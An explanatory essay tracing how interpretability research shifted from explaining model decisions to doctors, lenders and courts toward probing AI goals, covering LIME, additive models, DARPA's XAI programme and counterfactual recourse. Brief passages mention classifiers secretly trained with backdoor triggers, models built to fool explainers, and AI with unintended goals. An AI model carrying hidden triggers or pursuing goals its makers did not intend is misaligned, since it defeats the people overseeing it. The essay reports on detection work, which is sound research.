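# How the goals of machine learning interpretability changed from 2015 to 2026

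## What is interpretability, and why did people want it around 2015?

Interpretability is the effort to understand why a trained machine learning model behaves as it does. The word also refers to how easily a model can be understood in this way. Around 2015, the people who wanted interpretability mostly wanted it for doctors, loan officers and judges, for the patients, borrowers and defendants affected by their decisions, and for programmers who had to work out why a system had gone wrong. By 2026, the best-funded branch of the field was trying to find out whether AI systems have goals that their makers never intended. Either researchers in the field changed their goals or a second community formed alongside the first, and there is evidence for both explanations.

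### Models, weights and activations

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output and whose behaviour comes from examples, where an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote down. Suppose a company builds one to sort job applications. (The company is invented, but hiring was a stock example in the early papers.) It has ten years of records on the people it hired: each person's score on an entrance test, years of experience, months out of work in the previous five years, and the rating that a manager gave after the first year. These records are the training data. The simplest useful model multiplies each of the first three numbers by something and adds up the results:

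score = 0.6 × test + 0.3 × years of experience − 0.2 × months out of work

The three multipliers are the model's weights, and they were set by a training procedure rather than chosen by a person. The procedure started with arbitrary values, compared the resulting scores with the managers' ratings, and adjusted the weights repeatedly until the errors stopped shrinking. An applicant with a test score of 8, five years of experience and no gap gets 6.3. An otherwise identical applicant who spent a year out of work gets 3.9. If the company interviews everyone above 5, the second applicant misses the interview because of that year. The model is in deployment once the company runs it on real applications, and those applicants may not resemble the people in the records.

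A neural network does this kind of arithmetic many times over. Between its inputs and output are layers of small units called neurons, after a loose resemblance to nerve cells. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple rule such as replacing a negative result with zero, and passes the result on. The number a neuron produces for a particular input is its activation. The weights are fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from one applicant to the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-recognition network in which the first layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones faces or whole objects, without anyone programming them to do so.

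If the company puts two layers of 100 neurons each between its three inputs and the score, it has 300 + 10,000 + 100 = 10,400 weights to train. This is a small network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) already described networks with hundreds of layers and millions of adjustable numbers. The paper surveys explainable AI (XAI), the research tradition that produces explanations of model decisions for users, developers and regulators.

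People call such a network a black box, which is slightly misleading because the company can print out every weight and activation. But it cannot point to a single number that penalises a gap in employment. Any such penalty comes from thousands of weights acting together, and it may depend on the applicant's other answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The usual fallback is to ignore the insides and test the network on examples with known answers. But two networks that agree on every test example can still compute their answers differently, and one may rely on a pattern that still holds for next year's applicants while the other relies on a shortcut that doesn't.

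Researchers studied the insides of neural networks long before the public worried about how they worked. Barez and colleagues trace the practice back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks represent concepts. They also cite Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the internal states of a small network as it read sentences, and Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2014 visualised what the layers of an image classifier had learned. Around 2015, more people wanted explanations, and they wanted them for new reasons.

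### Lipton's five desiderata

By 2016, authors routinely called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded from the literature that the term was ill-defined, and that claims about interpretability therefore had a "quasi-scientific character". He had also considered the possibility that everyone agreed on a definition but nobody had written it down.

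Lipton began by asking what an explanation adds. The standard evaluation of a model only compares its predictions with the right answers, so people who have both and still ask for an interpretation must want something that this evaluation doesn't measure. Lipton called these further wants desiderata, and he thought they commonly arose when the training objective differed from what mattered in deployment. In one of his examples, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but typically can't express ethics or legality as a quantity for the training procedure to maximise.

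His first desideratum was trust, and he distinguished several meanings of it. If trusting a model means expecting it to be accurate, test results are enough and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means feeling at ease with the model, an explanation may help even when it does nothing else. Trust can also demand more than either of these. A police force may rely on a model to forecast crime accurately and still not trust it to allow for racial bias in the arrest data. Someone deciding whether to hand over control also needs to know which cases the model gets wrong, as well as how many. Nothing is lost by putting a model in charge if it errs only where people also err, but a model that gets wrong the cases people find easy needs a supervisor, however good its average.

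People also wanted interpretability to help them find causes. Models trained on labelled examples learn associations, and scientists hoped that interpreting these models would suggest causal hypotheses they could then test by experiment. Lipton gave the familiar caution that an unobserved factor could always be causing both of the associated variables.

He used "transferability" to mean that a model should keep working when circumstances change, including when its own use changes them. The standard example of failure was a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. He also gave the example of credit scores. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them more able to repay. If enough people do this, the score stops predicting what it used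 to.

Informativeness applies when a model advises a person who then decides. Lipton compared this to a doctoral student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference alone is not much use, even from a good adviser, because the student cannot combine it with what she already knows. A diagnostic model can be informative by pointing to similar past cases, without showing how it works.

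The fifth goal was fair and ethical decision-making. Courts were already using software to predict recidivism, the chance that an offender will offend again. High accuracy gives little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race. A prospective European "right to explanation" made the demand more urgent.

The motives on this list conflict in the case of the hiring model. The recruiters have to feel comfortable enough to use it. The personnel director wants to know whether career gaps cause poor work or whether some managers mark down parents who return from leave. The developers worry that applicants will learn about the penalty for gaps and start to disguise them. The interviewer wants to know what to ask about. A rejected applicant wants to know whether "months out of work" is a proxy for her sex. No single explanation serves all of these people, and one that serves the recruiters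 may harm the applicant. A tidy reason such as "limited recent experience" could reassure the recruiters while hiding whether the model penalized her for her sex. Lipton saw the same problem in human decisions, where journalists and social scientists had shown that hiring and admissions decisions credited to virtues like "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

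In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Zachary Lipton called the motives for interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant", and his emphasis was on the conflict between them. In his medical example, simple models may win doctors' trust in the short term but set back the longer-term aim of better health care if they predict less well.

Researchers' stated reasons for their work also differed from the field's public case for interpretability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 contributions and sorted the literature by nine goals: Lipton's five, plus confidence, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. They listed more than a hundred works under informativeness but only nine under trustworthiness, which several authors regarded as the field's primary aim. They listed fourteen under fairness, seven under causality and one under privacy awareness. These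 counts are only a rough guide, because the categories are loose and informativeness covers almost any attempt to give a simpler account of what a model does internally. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the concerns that made interpretability sound urgent motivated only a small part of the work.

The confusion about purposes persisted. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that the field still has no agreed standards. They point out that a new method elsewhere in machine learning has to beat the old ones on an established benchmark, while interpretability has no comparable signal of success.

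### Transparency, and explanations after the fact

Lipton sorted the proposed solutions as well as the motives. Some researchers aimed at transparency, meaning that a person can see how the model works. Others offered post-hoc explanations, which explain a trained model's output without simplifying the model.

He distinguished three levels at which a model might be transparent. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this for the three-weight hiring formula but not for the 10,400-weight network. Size matters more than the type of model. A linear formula with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. A person may still be able to follow one decision in an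 enormous tree, because the path to it can be short.

A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The hiring formula seems to qualify, with its penalty of 0.2 for each month out of work. But Lipton warned against taking such interpretations at face value. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Similarly, the penalty for months out of work might shrink or even change sign if the company added applicants' ages to its formula.

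Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a unique solution, even on new data. No such guarantee existed for deep networks when Lipton wrote, though they clearly worked.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later arranged the three kinds of transparency as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This works only because they shifted the meaning of algorithmic transparency towards the user's ability to follow how a model gets from input to output. In Lipton's sense of the term, a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. Anyone can work through a network of five neurons by hand, yet its training may settle on different weights from one run to the next. Lipton also thought that choosing between linear and deep models often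 meant giving up one kind of transparency for another, because a linear model usually needs heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and those inputs no longer mean much to a reader. So the popular claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not is true of training, but doubtful in nearly every other respect.

A post-hoc explanation could be a sentence of justification, a picture of what a network had learned, or the past cases the system treated as most similar to the present one. For images, the most popular form was the saliency map, which shows which parts of an input most affected the output. All of these let people keep their most accurate model and seek explanations afterwards. Lipton noted that humans are interpretable only in this way, if at all. People give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate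 from the one that produced the decision.

These explanations can be unreliable. Moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. Lipton also discussed a system in which one model chose actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, put the first model's situation into words. He observed that the second model's sentences might not faithfully describe the first model's decisions, "however plausible they appear".

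In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on software that processes language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) turned this remark into the distinction that researchers now use. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a recidivism prediction with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to receive.

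An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought perfect faithfulness was impossible, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses some of it. They asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

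Researchers have not agreed on how to do this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the distinction, and treats it as a matter of degree, to judge explanations that put a network's internal activity into words.

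### Explanation as a remedy for incomplete problems

Lipton had shown that people wanted different things from interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, looked for a single condition that makes it necessary. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, and pointed out that many systems work without explanations, such as software that places advertisements, sorts mail by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding. These systems don't need explanations either because mistakes have no serious consequences, or because people have studied the problem so thoroughly and tested the system so well in practice that they trust it despite its imperfections.

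They argued that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. If the statement leaves out something that matters, the training procedure cannot optimise for it and test scores cannot measure it. They distinguished this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and account for it. Similarly, if the hiring company has only 200 records, its estimate of the penalty for career gaps is uncertain, but a statistician can calculate by how much. If the managers who supplied the ratings disliked people who had taken parental leave, however, the statistician cannot calculate the resulting error, and another 2,000 ratings from the same managers would not reveal it.

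It follows that interpretability is partly a stopgap. Some researchers on privacy and fairness had by then turned their concerns into precise mathematical criteria, and Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that rigorous work on both had flourished without any need for explanations. Where no such definition exists, an explanation at least gives a person the chance to notice what the specification left out. (How to tell a good explanation from a bad one was a separate matter, for which they proposed three grades of test, from experts doing real tasks down to purely formal measures.)

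They gave five scenarios in which the problem is incomplete. The hiring model runs into all of them.

| Scenario | What the specification lacks | In the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | A full statement of what would count as knowledge | The company wants to learn what makes a good employee, and a ranked list does not tell it |
| Safety | A complete list of the situations in which the system may fail | Applications arrive from a country that scores the entrance test on another scale |
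| Ethics | A notion of fairness concrete enough to encode, or any warning of an unforeseen bias | The company leaves sex out of the inputs and overlooks months out of work |
| Mismatched objectives | The real goal, for which the system optimises a stand-in | Training fits managers' ratings, and the company wants good work |
| Multi-objective trade-offs | The exact terms on which two well-defined goals compete | Collecting less about applicants protects their privacy and makes the predictions worse |

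Safety and mismatched objectives were on the list by February 2017. The paper's opening paragraph cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others had published the year before, in the same sentence as work on discrimination and the right to explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote of an algorithm optimising "a proxy function for the ultimate goal". The glossary of Bengio and colleagues still uses similar language, defining goal misspecification as an objective that is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended.

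Their illustrations were more modest than the ones safety researchers use now. One was a clinical system designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Another was a semi-autonomous car for which nobody can list every test. In both, people left something out of the specification, and a person reading a good explanation might notice it. None of the five scenarios involves a model that learns a goal that fits all the training data but produces the wrong behaviour on new data. Bengio and colleagues list that failure separately as goal misgeneralisation.

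## How were explanations meant to earn trust and expose faults?

Lipton's example of a failed pneumonia model came from a real project. In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described what went wrong, then analysed some of the same data with a model that doctors could read.

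### The asthma rule

Neural networks predicted most accurately which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers also tried a system that learned rules people could read, and one of those rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

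The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The rule reflected the effect of the treatment rather than of asthma itself. A hospital that used such a model to decide admissions could have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

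Accuracy tests could not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data. A model that treated asthma as protective would even score better on these tests.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about patterns nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to keep them out of hospital too. Nobody could check the networks for such patterns, so the project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight responsible and change it.

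### Reading and editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g turns it into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline score that every patient starts from. Each fⱼ is a curve that converts one fact about the patient, such as age, into points added to or subtracted from the score. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two facts together, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. The training procedure fits the single curves first, then ranks the 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. The final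 model used ten pairs.

The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The baseline is roughly −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. If a patient's other terms add up to zero, the model predicts a risk of about 8% at age 40 and 14% at 86. One of the pairwise terms combines age with cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent this, because the points added for one would be the same whatever the value of the other.

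The new model also had a negative term for asthma, but a doctor could see it on a graph and either delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues had centred every term on zero, so deleting one would not push the predictions up or down overall. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and suspected the same cause. The project in the 1990s had missed both. These two findings are better evidence that a readable model exposes faults than the asthma term is, because everyone already knew about asthma.

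The additive model was readable with little loss of accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these data, so the additive model achieved most of that improvement.

However, judging whether a strange term is wrong requires knowledge from outside the model. Doctors could correct the asthma term because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they had no such knowledge about two small jumps in the age curve, at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the earlier jump came from retirement and changes in health insurance, and whether the later one was an artefact of the model. Like Lipton, they warned against treating such patterns as causal.

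The repaired model would probably do worse on the original test, because the asthma patients in the test data did survive more often. Whoever edits the term therefore has to put medical judgement above the test score. Caruana (2017) took this position in a talk, saying that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

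The method became harder to apply as models grew. For a second hospital problem, predicting which patients would be readmitted within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues had almost 4,000 facts about each patient and a model with more than 4,000 terms. They presented only the six terms that had added most to the risk for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted 93% chance of being readmitted, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

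### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also produces a short list of reasons for one prediction, but it works on any model, including one whose workings nobody can read. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input.

Suppose a model has labelled an online post as about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME makes thousands of copies of the post, deletes random words from each, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from which words are present. Copies that resemble the original count for more, and the formula is limited to a few words. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

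In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

with

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model, g is a candidate formula, and G is the set of formulas simple enough to consider. Each z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ records which words or patches are still in it. L is the sum of the squared differences between the model's outputs and the formula's, each multiplied by a closeness weight, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than K words, which limits formulas to K words. "Argmin" means the formula that makes the total smallest. Finding it exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses K words with a standard shortcut and then fits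 their weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues called an explanation locally faithful if it matched the model's behaviour near the input. This is weaker than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because two networks that agree on all the altered copies of the input get the same explanation even if they work differently inside. Some behaviour also can't be explained in terms of words or patches. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no particular patch is responsible, because the colour covers the whole image.

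Still, LIME found real faults. The atheism classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. They trained another version after removing many of the misleading words. Its accuracy was lower on the test posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so choosing between the two by test accuracy would have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

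Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, did better. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. After comparing explanations of the two classifiers, they were good at picking the one that worked better on the web pages. Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion, which took each worker less than four minutes a round.

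### The husky and the wolf

For their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features that Google's Inception network extracted from them. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

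The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs of wolves and huskies with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a wolf photographed without snow and a husky photographed in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

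Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The rise from 12 to 25 is fairly good evidence that the explanations helped people notice this fault, though no comparison group took a second look without them. The fault was also easy to show with LIME, since snow fills patches of an image. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because all the students saw a bad classifier. Explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same result.

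LIME's explanations were themselves uncertain. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traced some of this uncertainty to the way LIME samples altered copies of an input and fits a formula to them. Other researchers later built models designed to fool LIME.

By then LIME had a successor, SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it to bring several existing explanation methods, including LIME, into one framework. SHAP takes the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) ranked SHAP among the most used methods for explaining predictions, especially in biology and medicine.

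### Two senses of trust

Ribeiro and colleagues used "trust" in two senses. Sometimes they meant willingness to rely on a model. They warned that people won't use a model they don't trust, and cited evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept film recommendations. At other times they meant the ability to tell when relying on a model is justified, which is why they counted the students' loss of trust in the husky classifier as a success.

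Earning trust and exposing faults can conflict. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, Google's network gave "electric guitar" as the most likely label for a picture containing an acoustic guitar. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They wrote that this sort of explanation "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)". This was reasonable, since an understandable mistake suggests that the network relies on sensible features. But a user deciding whether to accept this label needed to trust it less.

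The two senses can differ widely, as in the case of a hypothetical doctor who receives 100 predictions, 80 of them right. Without explanations, she accepts 60 more or less at random, so about 12 of those are wrong. Persuasive explanations lead her to accept 90, of which about 18 are wrong. Explanations that let her distinguish good predictions from bad ones perfectly would lead her to accept only the 80 that are right. A researcher who measured only how often she accepted the model's advice would conclude that the persuasive explanations were better.

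In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2020) described this difference as one between warranted and unwarranted trust. They pointed out that too much or too little trust could lead people to misuse a system or stop using it. In their account, a person who trusts a model is vulnerable to its decisions and expects it to keep to some contract, which may be unstated. People therefore have to specify what the model is trusted to do before they can say whether the trust is warranted. For example, the husky classifier might keep to a contract to label photographs like its 20 training images but would break a contract to recognise wolves.

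Ribeiro and colleagues tried to measure whether users trusted only the predictions that deserved it, but partly with simulated users. They randomly declared a quarter of a model's input features untrustworthy and checked whether a simulated user who discounted those features would reject the predictions that depended on them. LIME beat the three alternatives. This is useful evidence about the information in the explanations, but it can't show what people do with that information, because people, unlike simulated users, can get tired or be convinced by a wrong explanation.

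### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made this kind of trust an official goal in its August 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. It wanted users to be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" what it called artificially intelligent partners. It had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue, or an operator deciding when to send out an autonomous vehicle. It was not targeting the affected people on Lipton's list, such as defendants and loan applicants.

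DARPA's programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation. Some teams modified neural networks, some built models that were readable from the start, and others followed LIME in treating the model as a black box. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the eleven teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (Michigan Tech, 2017) announced $808,450 over four years for part of the psychological work. The whole programme therefore probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

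DARPA insisted on tests with people. Gunning and Aha thought an explanation's effectiveness depended on how it helped its users, though they acknowledged that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient. The teams were to compare people who received full explanations with people who received partial ones or none. They would measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance on the task, and "appropriate trust and reliance", meaning whether users could tell when to trust the system's recommendations.

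This definition separates discriminating trust from willingness to rely on a system, but the programme did not always keep to that distinction. Gunning and Aha also wrote that explanations improve user trust, and described an interface "engendering trust in automation", without saying that trust should depend on whether the system was right. Correcting faults had a lower priority, and the evaluation plan marked it as extra credit. DARPA's call described it as the most sophisticated ability on its list and beyond most machine learning techniques of the time, although a doctor could correct a fault in Caruana's additive model by redrawing a graph.

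The programme's manager, Matt Turek, reviewed the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021. About 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked alone. His first conclusion was that people prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that give decisions without explanations. People could have the same preference even if the explanations misled them.

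Turek's conclusions about performance were more cautious. He found that explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make the work worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. This result is the closest to DARPA's definition of appropriate trust, but Turek didn't give the size of the effect. Other studies would have to measure how often explanations led people to follow a model's bad advice.

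In one project, radiologists saw past examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answers better than they could identify the condition. This suggests they had learned something about the algorithm itself, including where it was wrong, which a user needs to know to overrule it. A team at Carnegie Mellon University made a tool for finding classifiers that someone had secretly trained to make mistakes whenever a particular trigger appeared in the image. As of September 2020, a person using the tool was better at finding these classifiers than automated systems were. The University of California, Berkeley used explanations to check whether an image classifier was looking at the right evidence, and raised its accuracy at identifying bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%.

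Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes how, after the programme ended, the company carried the explanation toolkit into later Pentagon work on testing AI. DARPA has since tried a different approach to assurance in its CLARA programme, which took proposals in spring 2026 and combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. According to Granted AI, a site that covers research funding, DARPA still wants systems that people can understand, but it now defines assurance in terms of automated logical proofs.

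## What happened to explanations owed to people judged by an algorithm?

Defendants and loan applicants, whom DARPA's programme left out, are subject to decisions that other people make using AI systems. They may want to know the reasons for a decision, whether it was fair and how to get it changed. In 2016, some researchers expected European law to give them a right to this information.

Lipton suggested that punishing people according to their predicted risk of reoffending was usually unethical, in which case a good explanation of the prediction would not make the punishment acceptable. Credit scoring looked like an easier case. The US company FICO built its scores with logistic regression partly because the method was interpretable, and US law already required lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reason. But Ustun, Spangher and Liu pointed out in *Actionable Recourse in Linear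 Classification* (2018) that these notices may contain nothing an applicant can act on. A notice citing "short credit history", for example, leaves the applicant guessing how long a history would be enough.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, to take effect two years later. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the regulation would "effectively create" a right to explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make them in some cases, such as when the person consents, but it must then let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene. Articles 13 and 14 also entitle people to "meaningful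 information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that an applicant could learn whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. Fines for violations could reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that the right did not exist. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell restated the argument in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only once, in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The articles on "meaningful information" are binding, but Wachter and colleagues read them as requiring only a general overview of the system, which a company could put in a privacy notice before making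 a decision about anyone.

Other lawyers doubted that a right to an explanation would be much use even if it existed. Edwards and Veale asked in the subtitle of *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) whether people should have a "right to better decisions" instead.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to explain their decisions whether or not the law required it. They thought an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and that a person could do any of this without knowing how the model worked. They proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough.

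To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for a set of inputs x′ that gets the desired result and is as close as possible to the person's real inputs x:

arg min over x′, max over λ of [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

with

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here f is the model, which stays fixed, and y′ is the score the person needs. The first term penalises inputs whose score differs from y′, and the computer raises λ until the difference is negligible. The second term, d, measures how much the inputs change. It divides the change in each input k by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance between one person's value and the median. Without this step, a change of £1 in income would count as much as a change of one year in age.

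Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 150:

score = 2 × income + 3 × age − 3 × debt

A 30-year-old who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 60 + 90 − 30 = 120, so the lender turns her down. She could make up the missing 30 points in three simple ways:

| Change | Size of change | MAD among applicants | Distance |
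|---|---|---|---|
| Age from 30 to 40 | 10 years | 10 years | 1.0 |
| Income from £30,000 to £45,000 | £15,000 | £10,000 | 1.5 |
| Debt from £10,000 to nothing | £10,000 | £5,000 | 2.0 |

The first counterfactual is nearer than the other two or any mixture of the three. With λ at 0.01, the search would stop about 1.7 points short of 150, because the last few months of extra age would increase the distance by more than they reduced the first term. With λ at 1, it would stop within 0.02 points of 150. The lender can then truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been 40.

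Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a neural network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. The answers depended heavily on how distance was measured. When they used squared differences without rescaling, some of the counterfactuals contained impossible grade averages, such as 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance given above, the three white students got simple answers, such as an LSAT score of 34. The two black students would have needed a different LSAT score and would also have had to be white.

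### Recourse

Nobody can act on advice to be older or to change race. Wachter and colleagues knew that a single counterfactual might depend on facts a person could not alter, and suggested giving people several. Ustun and colleagues objected that even a long list might contain nothing feasible, and that a search which finds no feasible change has not proved that there isn't one. They wanted to know whether each person had recourse, which they defined as the ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that the person can act on. They put the question as another optimisation:

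minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a set of changes to the person's inputs x, and +1 stands for approval. A(x) contains only changes the person could make, so it excludes getting younger, giving up a PhD or owning a fractional number of credit cards. For linear models, standard software finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. In the paper's experiments, this took no more than a tenth of a second.

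If the lender in the example leaves age out of A(x), the applicant's nearest option is to earn £45,000. A 20-year-old with the same income and debt scores only 90. If the most she could do was earn £10,000 more and pay off all her debt, she would reach 140, which is still too low for approval, so she has no recourse. A transparent model can therefore leave people with no way to change its decision, even when its formula is short enough to print on the refusal letter.

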